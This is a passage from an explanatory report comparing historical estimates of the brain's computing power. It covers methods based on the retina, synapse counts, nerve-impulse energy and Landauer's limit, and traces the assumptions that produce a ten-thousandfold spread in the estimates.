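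Human cells may need larger models than rat cells. Shapira and colleagues describe an experiment that fitted networks of different depths to simulated human and rat cells from the same layers of the cortex. Deeper networks did better for both species, but at every depth they predicted the human cell less accurately than the rat cell.

A network that can predict a neuron may also be far more capable than the neuron itself. Carlsmith makes the analogy that a supercomputer may predict a hurricane, but this does not mean the hurricane can do whatever the supercomputer can. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed testing this directly by teaching a living pyramidal cell a task their network could learn, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence for a high value, but Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a single neuron could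 do it.

### Microtubules and the 1992 workshop

Some proposals of the period placed most of the brain's computing inside the neuron. Stuart Hameroff, an anaesthesiologist, and Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, suggested that the brain uses quantum states in microtubules, the protein tubes in a cell's internal skeleton. Penrose doubted that any ordinary computer could reproduce human thought, in which case no number of FLOP/s would be enough. In 2006, the physicist Jack Tuszynski counted the states that the proteins in microtubules can take and estimated 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain, or about 3 million operations per synaptic event.

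Bostrom called the quantum proposal implausible and assumed that quantum effects don't matter for modelling thought. Carlsmith argues more generally that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only by changing the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a program that reproduces those signals can ignore the rest. By Tuszynski's figure, each neuron performs 10^10 operations per second, yet it sends about one spike per second or fewer. This doesn't refute the figure, because a short output can take a lot of computing, as a chess move does. But the proposal's supporters still have to show that microtubule activity affects when neurons fire, and that simpler models can't predict the effect.

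Some participants at a 1992 workshop held by Thinking Machines Corporation also doubted that neurons are simple. *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) reports broad agreement there that minds could run on nonbiological hardware, but much debate about how powerful that hardware would have to be. A minority thought the largest computers were already within three orders of magnitude of the brain. The majority accepted Moravec's view that computers would catch up in 10 to 40 years. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed. If so, computers could be as much as ten orders of magnitude short of the brain.

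The fastest machines of the time ran at about 10 gigaflops, or 10^10 FLOP/s. The optimistic minority's view therefore implies at most about 10^13 FLOP/s for the brain, in line with Moravec's 1988 estimate. The pessimists' gap of ten orders of magnitude implies 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 300,000 operations per synaptic event. The Beniaguev network needs more operations than that, so the pessimists' figure was not absurd as a guess about how hard neurons are to imitate. Compared with the much smaller networks that came later, it looks far too high.

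### Redundancy, noise and simple units

An event may also be worth less than one operation. Bostrom observed that large pools of neurons often have to fire together for their signal to stand out from the noise. If 100 neurons send the same message to the same targets, a program can add it once for the whole pool, so each event takes one hundredth of an operation. He expected programmers would eventually replace whole modules of 1,000 neurons with something that needs less computation, but perhaps only after they had built a brain-like AI and could study it.

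Moravec's estimate does not have to assume much redundancy if firing rates are as low as the energy evidence suggests. His figure of 10^14 instructions per second is equivalent to 0.3 instructions per cortical synaptic event at a firing rate of 1 Hz, and three at 0.1 Hz.

Noise is also a reason to doubt that programs need millisecond precision. Carlsmith cites a simulation in which changing one spike among millions reorganised the whole network's activity within half a second. Real brains keep working despite much larger disturbances, so the exact time of each spike probably doesn't matter in most circuits. Exceptions include the barn owl's sound-locating system, which relies on very precise timing.

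Recordings from living animals provide some support for modelling neurons as simple units. Lynn (2025), in *Direct dependencies between neurons explain activity*, modelled each neuron's activity as a weighted sum of other neurons' activity, passed through a smooth threshold. In a recording of 1,485 neurons from the mouse hippocampus, a typical model needed 214 inputs and explained over 90% of the variability in the neuron's firing. In the mouse visual cortex, 108 inputs explained 91%. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, five inputs explained 62%.

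A program running such a model adds one weight for each active input and considers a few hundred inputs instead of thousands of synapses. The integrate-and-fire model's poor score, which seems to contradict this result, came from a very different test. Lynn grouped the hippocampal activity into windows of 30 milliseconds, which hides fine timing, and studied the patterns that occur in a behaving animal, not random input. Lynn also chose inputs by how well they predicted the neuron's activity, without data on which cells were connected to it, so part of the model's success may come from neurons that respond to the same outside influence. The result is therefore better evidence that neural activity is redundant than that neurons are simple.

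A program may be able to reproduce the output of some small circuits without simulating their neurons. Carlsmith describes a circuit of about 30 neurons in the stomachs of crabs and related animals, which produces a rhythm to control the muscles. Simulated circuits with very different synapse strengths produce much the same rhythm, so a program might generate it directly. But Eve Marder, who studies this circuit, warned that its biological details help it switch smoothly between rhythms, which most models fail to do.

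Bostrom assumed that simple standardised units could replace real neurons without much loss. In *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) built networks whose units could be made simpler or more complex, and tested them on adding spoken digits and predicting text. Adding more units improved performance without any change to the units themselves. With a fixed total number of parameters, however, units of intermediate complexity did best. On the text task, the best design had 512 units with 15 memory values each, and with four times as many parameters it had 1,024 units with 25 each. These results suggest that a computer can make up for simpler neurons by using more of them, but that the simplest units are not necessarily the most efficient way to reproduce the brain's processing.

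### Converting MIPS to FLOP/s

A forecaster who chooses a number of operations per synaptic event also has to specify the kind of operation. When Sandberg objected to MIPS in the 1998 exchange, Moravec replied that he used the unit only as a convenient common notation. He converted scores from standard test suites, counting one point on Spec92 as 1 MIPS and one point on Spec95 as 40 MIPS. He considered these suites representative of most programs because they test memory as well as arithmetic. The conversion puts different computers on one scale, but it can't be used to rate a brain directly, because a brain can't run the tests.

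Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom later compared the two ratings across real computers. Grace (2015) gives their formula, in millions of FLOP/s (MFLOPS), as:

MFLOPS = 2.3 × MIPS^0.89.

Moravec's 100 million MIPS (10^14 instructions per second) converts to 2.3 × (10^8)^0.89 = 3 × 10^7 MFLOPS, or 3 × 10^13 FLOP/s. This is about a third as many floating-point operations as instructions.

Because the exponent is less than one, the answer also depends on whether the conversion is done before or after scaling from the retina to the whole brain. The retina's 1,000 MIPS convert to about 1.1 × 10^9 FLOP/s. Multiplying that by Moravec's scaling ratio of 100,000 gives 1.1 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the brain, more than three times the result of converting the total. The formula describes whole computers and gives no basis for choosing whether to treat the brain as one enormous computer or 100,000 small ones.

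## Dividing the brain's power by the energy of a nerve impulse

Sending a signal takes energy, and the brain has a limited supply, which caps the number of signals it can send each second. Merkle calculated this maximum as a third estimate, alongside those from the retina and from synapse counts. The calculation uses only two inputs, the power available and the energy of one operation. Merkle posted it to the online discussion group sci.nanotech in June 1989, two months before it appeared in print.

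### One jump along a nerve fibre

Merkle took a textbook figure of 25 watts for the whole brain's power. He expected a significant fraction to go to things other than computing, so he rounded it down to 10 watts. More recent figures for the whole brain are lower. Chirimuuta's *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence* quotes about 17 watts, and the Santa Fe Institute's *Working group asks, what’s the benefit of a brain?* (2026) gives 15 to 20.

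Merkle wanted a basic operation that the brain could not compute without, and chose the movement of a spike along an axon. Many long axons have a fatty insulating coat called myelin. About every millimetre, a gap in the coat, called a node of Ranvier, exposes the membrane. According to *The node of Ranvier in CNS pathology*, sodium ions enter the axon only at these gaps, and the coat reduces the charge needed to change the voltage of the stretches between them. The spike therefore travels faster and uses less energy, in effect jumping from one node to the next. Merkle called one jump of about a millimetre a Ranvier operation.

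To find its energy, he treated the membrane as a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge on either side of a thin insulator. Capacitance, measured in farads, is the charge stored per volt. A nerve membrane has a capacitance of one microfarad per square centimetre, or 10^-14 farads per square micron, so a node of 30 square microns has a capacitance of 3 × 10^-13 farads. The insulated stretch beside it is 500 times as long, but myelin lowers its capacitance per square micron by a factor of 250, so the stretch has twice the node's capacitance. Together they have 9 × 10^-13 farads.

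The inside of a resting axon is at about −60 millivolts. Sodium is also more concentrated outside than inside, which pushes it inward as strongly as another 50 millivolts would, for a total of 110 millivolts. The energy stored in a capacitor is half its capacitance times the voltage squared:

½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² = 5 × 10^-15 joules.

A passing spike discharges the membrane, and the cell uses energy to charge it again. Dividing 10 watts by 5 × 10^-15 joules per Ranvier operation gives 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At that rate, all the brain's spikes together can travel at most two billion kilometres each second. Merkle thought the estimate was probably too high, because thicker axons and axons without myelin use more energy, but unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

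Merkle's energy figure is fairly accurate, though partly because two errors offset each other. A node two microns long with an area of 30 square microns, which he called relatively small, would be on an axon nearly five microns thick. Many axons in the brain are much thinner, with nodes only about one micron long. For an axon one micron thick, his method gives about 10^-15 joules per jump, a fifth of his figure.

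However, recharging the membrane takes more energy than the membrane stores. The cell pumps sodium back out using one molecule of ATP, its fuel, for every three ions (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012, *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*). Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the brain and AI*, puts the energy of one ATP molecule at 10^-19 joules. Merkle's axon would take in about 620,000 sodium ions per jump, and pumping them out would use 2 × 10^-14 joules, four times his estimate. For the thinner axon, the pump would use about 4 × 10^-15 joules, close to his original number. For a long time there was little to check his estimate against, and in 2011 Neishabouri and Faisal still wrote, in *The metabolic efficiency of myelinated vs unmyelinated axons*, that nobody had directly estimated how much energy a spike uses in a myelinated fibre.

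### From millimetres to synapses

To compare this limit with his synapse count, Merkle needed the average distance between synapses, which neuroscience textbooks did not normally give. He estimated it from the speed of vision. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse delays a signal by about one millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That makes one synapse per millimetre, so one Ranvier operation corresponds to one synaptic event. The brain can therefore have at most 2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second.

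This is the weakest step in the argument. Merkle counted the synapses along a single route from neuron to neuron. But an axon has many branches, so each spike reaches thousands of synapses, and his route includes only one of these synaptic events at each stage. The figure of 100 synapses is also a maximum. If recognising an image took a chain of only ten, the same reasoning would put synapses ten millimetres apart and lower the limit tenfold, even though the brain's wiring would be the same.

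According to Lennie, the average human cortical neuron has about 100 millimetres of axon within the cortex and makes 17,500 synapses, or 175 per millimetre. The total length of axon in the cortex also shows that one synapse per millimetre is far too few. If its 3.3 × 10^14 synapses were a millimetre apart, the cortex would need 330 million kilometres of axon. Lennie's density of four kilometres of axon per cubic millimetre of cortex gives a total of only 1.9 million kilometres.

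Changing only the synapse density, to 175 per millimetre, raises Merkle's limit to 3.5 × 10^17 synaptic events per second, above even Bostrom's estimate. But this combines figures for two different kinds of axon. Lennie's 100 millimetres consists of thin branches without myelin, where the spike has to charge the entire membrane as it travels. In his energy budget, a spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, and the third used along the axon comes to about 8 × 10^-13 joules per millimetre, roughly 160 times Merkle's figure.

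Dividing that energy among 175 synapses gives 4.5 × 10^-15 joules for each one, close to Merkle's figure of 5 × 10^-15. He underestimated the number of synapses per millimetre and the energy per millimetre by nearly the same factor, so 10 watts would still power about 2 × 10^15 synaptic events per second. This is a coincidence, because his argument about vision does not depend on how much energy an axon uses. The estimate also assumes that the brain can use all 10 watts to move spikes along axons.

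### Where the brain's energy goes

Physiologists have since estimated how much energy each part of the signalling process uses. The best-known estimate is for the grey matter of rodents, which contains most of the cell bodies and synapses. *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (Attwell and Laughlin, 2001) attributes 47% of the signalling energy there to spikes, 34% to the effects of transmitter on receiving cells and 13% to maintaining the resting voltage. BioNumbers' *Specific energy usage in neocortex* gives Attwell and Laughlin's total as 3.29 × 10^9 molecules of ATP per neuron per second, at an average of four spikes per second. Each spike therefore used about 390 million molecules, not counting its effects on other cells.

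That figure was too high. Attwell and Laughlin had calculated the smallest amount of sodium that could produce a spike and multiplied it by four, a factor that came from the giant axon of the squid. In the squid, potassium flows out while sodium is still flowing in, so the two currents partly cancel and the cell needs extra sodium. Later recordings from mammals showed much less overlap. Howarth and colleagues used a factor of 1.24 for cortical neurons, which reduced the estimated energy use of spikes by 69%. In the revised estimate, spikes used 21% of the signalling energy, receiving synapses 50% and maintaining the resting voltage 20%.

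These percentages leave out housekeeping, such as making proteins and moving materials around the cell, which uses 25% to 50% of the total energy. Including it reduces the share used for spikes to between 10% and 16%. If the whole human brain used its 17 watts in the same proportions, spikes would take 1.8 to 2.7 watts.

The exact amount of energy a spike uses is still uncertain. Ju, Hines and Yu (2016), in *Cable energy function of cortical axons*, calculated that counting sodium ions underestimates the energy a spike uses along an axon by 20% to 70%. A review, *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, accepts the lower sodium figure but suggests that older budgets may have underestimated the energy synapses use to recycle the packets that hold their transmitter. Another review, *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, attributes 80% of the brain's energy to synapses. If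 that is right, even less is left for axons, and none of these budgets allots them anywhere near 10 watts.

Merkle based his calculation on myelinated axons, whose spikes use less than 1% of white matter's energy, according to *Axonal energy metabolism, and the effects in aging and neurodegenerative diseases*. Even if white matter used all of the brain's 17 watts, these spikes would use less than 0.17 watts. At Merkle's figure for the energy per Ranvier operation, 0.17 watts would power 3.4 × 10^13 operations per second, about a sixtieth of his limit.

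Lennie's figures allow a fuller correction for the human cortex. He puts the number of neurons at 1.9 × 10^10, each firing 0.16 times per second on average, which makes about 3 × 10^9 spikes per second. Each spike and its effects use 2.4 × 10^9 molecules of ATP, so the total is about 0.73 watts, of which only 0.24 watts goes to carrying spikes along axons. Each row of the table includes the corrections in the rows above it.

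| Change to Merkle's calculation | Synaptic events per second |
|---|---|
| None | 2 × 10^15 |
| 175 synapses per millimetre instead of one | 3.5 × 10^17 |
| Energy per millimetre of an axon without myelin | 2.2 × 10^15 |
| Energy used at synapses and in dendrites included | 7.3 × 10^14 |
| 0.73 watts for the cortex's spikes instead of 10 watts | 5.3 × 10^13 |

The final row is the number of synapses in the cortex multiplied by Lennie's firing rate. Once the energy method includes all the energy a spike uses, it becomes the synapse-counting method, with the energy supply determining the firing rate. Howarth and colleagues' lower estimate of the energy per spike would raise the sustainable rate from 0.16 to 0.22 per second and the total to 7.3 × 10^13, a small change compared with the others.

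Merkle's count of 10^16 synaptic events per second is five times his energy limit, which is supposed to be a maximum. Taken literally, one of the two figures must be wrong, though Merkle thought they agreed well because the limit was "only slightly smaller". The error could be in the energy figure, which was uncertain, but the measured firing rates suggest that the synapse count was the main problem.

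Sandberg reports a similar calculation by the physicist Karlheinz Meier, who assumed the brain uses 20 watts. Meier had 10^11 neurons firing once per second at 10^-10 joules per spike, which uses 10 watts. Another 10 watts goes to 10^15 synapses, each receiving about one signal per second at 10^-14 joules. Together these use all 20 watts, leaving no energy for resting voltages or housekeeping. In Lennie's estimate, spikes and synaptic transmission together take at most 15% of the cortex's energy. With 15% of 20 watts, Meier's energy figures would allow 1.5 × 10^14 synaptic signals per second.

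### Signals sent and work done

Merkle's limit applies to the number of signals the brain can send. The computer power needed to do the same job also depends on how much computing a neuron does with each signal it receives. For the same energy use, a brain with 5 × 10^13 synaptic events per second could be equivalent to 5 × 10^13 operations per second if each event takes one addition, or 3 × 10^16 if each takes the 600 operations that Spieler and colleagues' small neuron model needs.

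Merkle's limit also does not cover processing that happens without spikes, as in most of the retina's neurons. Chirimuuta, drawing on work by Peter Sterling and Simon Laughlin, argues that most signalling in the brain consists of chemical reactions that use little energy and act over short distances, while spikes, which use much more, are reserved for messages that have to travel far and arrive at a precise time. If so, the energy of a spike is the wrong number to divide by for much of what the brain does. A computer may not have to imitate all those reactions, though, since many of them may have no effect on behaviour.

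A computer might also need far fewer operations for a task than the number of signals the brain sends to do it. Sandberg points out that a computer can add a list of a thousand numbers almost instantly, while a person might take an hour. The computer needs 999 additions, but the person's cortex would have about 2 × 10^17 synaptic events in that hour at the rate in the table's last row.

Merkle recognised that spikes and synaptic events were low-level operations, and thought this explained why his estimate from the retina, which counted analog additions, was a hundred times lower. But he ignored the distinction when he wrote that a desktop computer built with nanotechnology, performing 10^25 gate operations per second, would have the abilities of a billion to a trillion people. Dividing 10^25 by his range for the brain, 10^13 to 10^16 operations per second, gives those numbers, but it treats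 one switch of a logic gate as one brain operation. If a useful operation takes 10,000 switching events, as in Mead's digital chips, the computer would match between 100,000 and 100 million people.

### Mead's energy per operation

Mead instead divided the brain's power by its speed to find how much energy it used per operation. He already had a figure for the speed, 10^16 operations per second, and dividing "a few watts" by it gave about 10^-16 joules. A microprocessor in 1990 used about 10^-7 joules per operation, so he concluded that the brain was a billion times more efficient. He also concluded that it was ten million times more efficient than the best digital technology he could imagine.

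Mead did not think neurons were made of better parts than computers. Switching a single transistor took about 10^-13 joules, a millionth of the energy a microprocessor used for one operation. Microprocessors used 100 times more energy because they had to charge the wires between transistors, and another 10,000 times more because each operation switched so many transistors. Mead therefore proposed building chips that computed directly with the physics of each transistor, as he believed nerve cells did with their own physics.

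Mead's figure for the brain depends entirely on the number of synaptic events, though his argument about chip design does not depend much on the exact value. The cortex uses 44% of the brain's energy, or about 7.5 watts. At 3.3 × 10^13 to 3.3 × 10^14 synaptic events per second, each event uses between 2 × 10^-14 and 2 × 10^-13 joules, which is 200 to 2,000 times Mead's estimate. This reduces the brain's advantage over a 1990 microprocessor from a factor of a billion to between 400,000 and four million.

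Digital chips then improved much further than Mead had expected. Mead (2022), in *Neuromorphic Engineering*, describes a hypothetical digital chip for running a neural network with 10^12 weights. The chip would use 0.05 joules to process each input, or 5 × 10^-14 joules per weight, including the multiplication, the addition and moving the weight to where it is needed. That is within the range for a synaptic event in the cortex. The comparison favors the chip because it uses only 4-bit numbers and stores every weight on the chip itself. Keeping the weights on separate memory chips would take 10 to 100 times more power. Still, 5 × 10^-14 joules is 20,000 times less than the 10^-9 joules that Mead had given as the ultimate limit for a digital operation, although he was then thinking of general-purpose processors.

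The physicist Lawrence Krauss used a comparison like Mead's to argue that thinking machines were a long way off. He wrote that a computer with the processing power and memory of a human mind would need over 10 terawatts, nearly as much as all of humanity uses. Sandberg objected that starting from an assumed speed and calculating the energy "will give you any answer you want". Computers at the time used about 25 billionths of a joule per operation on average, so he calculated that Krauss must have assumed about 4 × 10^20 operations per second for the brain. With Moravec's figure of 10^14, the same computers would need only 2.5 megawatts.

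### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

Physics also sets a limit that does not depend on how neurons work. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information releases a minimum amount of heat, a result known as Landauer's principle. Erasing a bit means putting a device into a fixed state, say zero, whether it held a zero or a one before. The device no longer carries any trace of which it was, and the lost distinction has to pass into the surroundings as heat. The minimum is:

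k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At body temperature, 310 kelvins, this comes to 3.0 × 10^-21 joules. A brain running on 20 watts can therefore erase at most 6.7 × 10^21 bits per second.

Sandberg gave a ceiling of 1.6 × 10^22. He used the same 20 watts but put the minimum energy at 1.3 × 10^-21 joules, less than half the correct value for body temperature. The mistake hardly matters for his purposes, because both ceilings are far above the usual estimates. Even the lower, corrected ceiling is 67 million times Moravec's 10^14 and 670,000 times Merkle's highest figure of 10^16.

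If each operation erases one bit, the ceiling rules out only very high estimates. Leitl's 10^20 operations per second is below it, but the 10^22 to 10^25 FLOP/s that Sandberg once used "just to be on the safe side" is above it. The brain's signals use far more energy than the minimum needed to erase a bit. By Merkle's figure, the energy of one Ranvier operation could erase 1.7 million bits.

The ceiling would be lower if each operation erased many bits, as ordinary computer arithmetic does when it overwrites numbers. Sandberg considered a simulation that treats each of the brain's 8 × 10^14 synapses as a separate Hodgkin-Huxley model, each needing 1.2 million floating-point operations per second. With the corrected energy, 20 watts allows about 8.4 million bit erasures per synapse per second, or seven per operation, which is too few to overwrite a single 32-bit number. An ordinary computer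 at body temperature, however well built, could not run this simulation on the brain's power supply. But nobody has shown that matching the brain requires such a detailed simulation, and a computer can use more than 20 watts.

The brain may actually erase only a tiny amount of information by comparison. Sandberg cites Michael Monteforte and Fred Wolf, who found that networks of simple model neurons lost about one bit per spike. At one spike per second, 10^11 such neurons would lose 10^11 bits per second, which requires at least 3 × 10^-10 watts. A real neuron may well erase far more than the model does. Even so, the estimate shows that little can be inferred from the brain's 20 watts about how much information it processes, since it could be using tens of billions of times more energy than the principle requires.

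The number of bits a brain erases may also differ from the number of operations a computer needs to imitate it. A planet orbiting a star erases almost no information, but a computer needs a good deal of arithmetic to predict its path. Landauer's principle sets a limit on the computer power needed only if the brain has no processes that erase few bits but take many operations to simulate, or if a program can do without them. Open Philanthropy also consulted David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute on how the principle applies to the brain. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), he notes that Landauer's original formula covers only a simple case.

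Carlsmith nevertheless thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more computer power than this kind of limit allows, and puts the chance that it takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10%. He does not consider the argument from Landauer's principle conclusive, but he draws confidence from related arguments that do not all rely on the principle, from experts who found them convincing, and from the much lower numbers his other methods produced.

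## Which assumptions account for the ten-thousandfold spread

Comparing the forecasters' inputs can show why they disagreed, although the physical limits are too high to show which forecaster was closest to the truth. Dividing each total by the number of neurons makes the comparison easier, because it gives the amount of processing each author assigned to a typical neuron.

Sandberg and Bostrom collected many of the estimates in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, a 2008 report for the Future of Humanity Institute on what it would take to simulate a brain. In one of them, from 1996, Malickas assumed 10^11 neurons with 100 to 10,000 synapses each, active 100 to 1,000 times per second, which gives 10^15 to 10^18 synaptic operations per second.

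The last column of the table uses each author's own number of neurons, or 10^11 if the author gave no single figure.

| Year | Author | Method | Unit | Result per second | Per neuron per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Moravec | Retina, compromise ratio | Instructions | 10^13 | 100 |
| 1989 | Merkle | Retina, neuron ratio | Analog additions | 10^12 to 10^14 | 100 |
| 1989 | Merkle | Energy | Ranvier operations | 2 × 10^15 | 20,000 |
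| 1989 | Merkle | Synapses | Synapse operations | 10^16 | 100,000 |
| 1990 | Mead | Synapses | "Complex operations" | 10^16 | 100,000 |
| 1996 | Freitas | Synapses | Bits | 10^14 | 10,000 |
| 1996 | Malickas | Synapses | Synaptic operations | 10^15 to 10^18 | 10,000 to 10^7 |
| 1997 | Sarpeshkar | Synapses | Synaptic operations | 1.8 × 10^15 | 18,000 |
| 1998 | Moravec | Retina, volume ratio | Instructions | 10^14 | 1,000 |
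| 1998 | Sandberg | Links between cortical columns | Instructions | 10^16 | 330,000 |
| 1998 | Bostrom | Synapses | Bits, relabelled "ops" | 2.5 × 10^17, rounded to 10^17 | 2.5 × 10^6 |
| 1999 | Kurzweil | Synapses | Calculations | 2 × 10^16 | 200,000 |

Every estimate based on the retina gives 1,000 operations per neuron or fewer, and every other estimate gives 10,000 or more. The choice of unit does not explain this gap. Freitas and Bostrom both counted bits, yet Bostrom's figure per neuron is 250 times Freitas's.

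Counting events can also produce a low number. Moravec counted switching events for his first estimate, in the 1970s, and got about 10^12 operations per second, the lowest of his three figures. He counted changes in the state of neurons, which are thousands of times less common than spikes arriving at synapses.

### The gap in five steps

Moravec's 1988 estimate and Bostrom's 1998 estimate mark the two ends of the usual range. Without Bostrom's rounding, they differ by a factor of 25,000. Five changes of assumption, whose factors multiply, account for the difference. The measured number of synaptic events in the cortex, 3.3 × 10^14 per second if neurons fire once per second, links the retina method to the synapse counts.

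| Assumption | From | To | Factor | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling ratio between retina and brain | 10,000 | 100,000 | 10 | 1.0 |
| What to count | 10^14 instructions that reproduce function | 3.3 × 10^14 synaptic events | 3.3 | 0.5 |
| Number of synapses | 3.3 × 10^14 | 5 × 10^14 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| Firing rate | 1 Hz | 100 Hz | 100 | 2.0 |
| Operations per synaptic event | 1 | 5 | 5 | 0.7 |
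| All five | 10^13 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 25,000 | 4.4 |

The firing rate accounts for almost half of the gap. If neurons fire only 0.1 times per second, the firing rate accounts for three orders of magnitude instead of two. The cortex then has 3.3 × 10^13 synaptic events per second, a third of Moravec's later estimate of 10^14, so the second row becomes a reduction. At measured firing rates, a plain count of synaptic events is within about a factor of three of that estimate.

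Moravec's total is close to the event count at 1 Hz partly because his scaling ratio is generous. A retina of realistic size gives a ratio of about 14,000 if only its processing layer counts. That ratio would lower Moravec's total to 1.4 × 10^13, and the event count would be 24 times as high. Scaling by neuron count gives a ratio of 1,000, which would make the event count 330 times Moravec's total.

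Different assumptions explain the gaps between other pairs of estimates. Kurzweil's total is 200 times Moravec's later one, and the firing rate accounts for the whole difference. Kurzweil assumed 10^14 connections, each operating 200 times per second. If each had operated once per second, his total would have been 10^14, the same as Moravec's.

In Merkle's article, the estimate based on synapses is 1,000 times the middle value of the estimate based on the retina. His firing rate of 10 Hz accounts for a factor of ten, and his high number of synapses for a factor of three. The remaining factor of about 33, the largest of the three, comes from his choice to count synaptic events instead of the additions needed to do the retina's work.

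The number of synapses matters more than it appears to in the table, where its effect is small only because Bostrom's figure happened to be close to the measured one. Malickas's range for the number spans two orders of magnitude, and Witham assumed 10^13 synapses while Merkle assumed 10^15. Electron microscopy has since narrowed the range for the cortex to about one order of magnitude.

Most of the forecasters assumed one operation per event, so this assumption adds little to the spread between their estimates, but it is much less certain than their agreement suggests. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* compares the brain with real computers using "traversed edges per second", a measure of how fast a computer can follow the connections in a large network. It puts the brain at 1.8 × 10^13 to 6.4 × 10^14 traversed edges per second. Eight supercomputers had a median of 1.9 billion traversed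 edges per second for every trillion FLOP/s, or about 530 floating-point operations per edge. If the brain had the same ratio, its processing power would be between 10^16 and 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts has not investigated whether the brain's ratio is similar, and there is little reason to expect that it is. Supercomputers are designed mainly for arithmetic, so they can do many calculations for each connection they can follow. Still, a factor of 530 is 2.7 orders of magnitude, which is more than the firing rate contributes at 1 Hz.

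The firing rate also affects whether a brain-like computer would run short of speed or memory. Bostrom expected it to run short of speed. He assumed that computers have about one byte of memory for each operation per second and that a synapse needs about one byte. At 100 signals per second, a computer fast enough to handle a synapse would have about 100 bytes for it. At one signal per second, it would have about as much memory as it needs, and at 0.1, only about a tenth.

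### The retina calculated both ways

Applying both methods to the retina removes the scaling ratio from the comparison. Bostrom's inputs give each neuron 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10^6 operations per second. The retina has 10^8 neurons, so by his method it would need 2.5 × 10^14 operations per second, which is more than Moravec's estimate for the entire brain. Moravec's figure for the retina is 10^9.

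| | Moravec's retina method | Bostrom's inputs | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | 10^9 | 2.5 × 10^14 | 250,000 |
| Brain, scaling the retina by neurons | 10^12 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 250,000 |
| Brain, scaling the retina by volume | 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^17 | 2,500 |

The gap is a hundred times smaller for the brain than for the retina because Moravec scaled up his retina estimate by volume. His retina figure works out at ten instructions per second for each neuron and his brain figure at 1,000, so he in effect treated one brain neuron as equal to a hundred retinal ones.

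Bostrom seems to have missed this step. He described Moravec's method as multiplying the average capacity of a neuron by the number of neurons in the brain. That calculation gives 10 × 10^11 = 10^12 operations per second, not the 10^14 he quoted.

Bostrom expected the retina to be less redundant than the cortex, because evolution and individual learning have probably optimised a low-level task such as edge detection more thoroughly than higher thought. But if redundancy explains the whole gap, his inputs imply that the retina is redundant by a factor of 250,000. If the cortex is at least as redundant, the estimate for the brain falls to 10^12 operations per second or fewer, at most a hundredth of his lower bound.

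A better explanation is that Bostrom's inputs do not suit the retina. Most retinal neurons do not fire spikes, so they have no firing rate to put into the formula. His 100 Hz could still serve as an update rate for these cells, but his 5,000 synapses per neuron would be far too many for a photoreceptor.

Counting only the million ganglion cells, which do fire spikes, reduces the total to 2.5 × 10^12 operations per second, 2,500 times Moravec's figure. Even this total is doubtful, because ganglion cells receive most of their input from cells that do not spike and send their spikes to synapses in the brain. The retina therefore contains few synaptic events of the kind Bostrom counted, and the factor of 250,000 cannot measure the retina's inefficiency.

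### Counting events or reproducing function

Moravec rejected event counts because he cared only about the final computation. His estimate of 10^14 instructions per second assumed that efficient programs could do the work of groups of a thousand neurons. He allotted each group a million instructions per second, while Bostrom's inputs imply 2.5 billion operations per second for a group of the same size.

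Carlsmith tried event counting on a machine whose speed is known. The V100, a processor used for AI, has 2 × 10^10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 10^9 times per second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10^19 operations per second. The chip can perform about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the count is about 200,000 times too high.

Two errors probably explain the overestimate. Most transistors do not switch at every clock tick, just as most neurons do not fire at their maximum rate, and each useful operation takes many switching events. If an operation takes 10,000 switching events, as Mead estimated for the chips of 1990, the transistors in a V100 running at full speed switch a total of 10^18 times per second. The assumed switching rate is then 20 times too high, and counting each switching event as an operation adds another factor of 10,000.

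Simulating a chip transistor by transistor is also very inefficient. Carlsmith cites an attempt to do this for the 6502, a simple microprocessor that ran at about a million clock cycles per second. A computer running at a billion cycles per second simulated only 1,000 of the chip's cycles each second, so each simulated cycle took about a million of the computer's cycles.

These examples support Moravec's objection but do not show how large the correction for the brain should be, because nobody understands most of the brain the way engineers understand which events in a chip make up a multiplication. Carlsmith adds that counting parts without understanding them can also give too low a figure, if the parts do more than assumed.

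Measuring function partly protects against that mistake. Paul Hughes, who took part in the 1998 exchange with Hanson and Sandberg, complained that Moravec treated neurons as simple switches. Hughes wrote that Moravec would have to raise his estimate by at least two orders of magnitude if microtubules turned out to be vital to the brain's computing. Moravec replied that he had started from the whole retina, not from neurons. Anything microtubules contribute to detecting edges is already part of the output a robot-vision program has to match.

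This is a good answer for the retina, though Moravec allowed that the retina might provide "results no one yet suspects", and physiologists have since found several. It is less convincing for the rest of the brain, because cortical neurons may rely on a mechanism that retinal neurons lack, perhaps for learning, and a comparison with the retina would leave it out.

Some evidence also suggests that programs could replace large groups of neurons using little computation. Carlsmith cites a 2017 study by Wärnberg and Kumar, which suggests that about ten variables can describe the activity of a local network of thousands of neurons. Moravec's estimate for a thousand neurons would allow 100,000 instructions per second for each variable. Meister told Carlsmith that the brain probably uses so many neurons for one variable because a single neuron is too unreliable, a problem computers do not have.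 But the ten variables may leave out details that determine what a network does next, so a program might need more than ten to replace it.

Wlodzislaw Duch, a computational intelligence researcher, raised a related difficulty in the same exchange. He wrote that scientists could simulate a few spiking neurons well or a larger number crudely, but that the crudely simulated neurons could not do the same job as the well-simulated ones.

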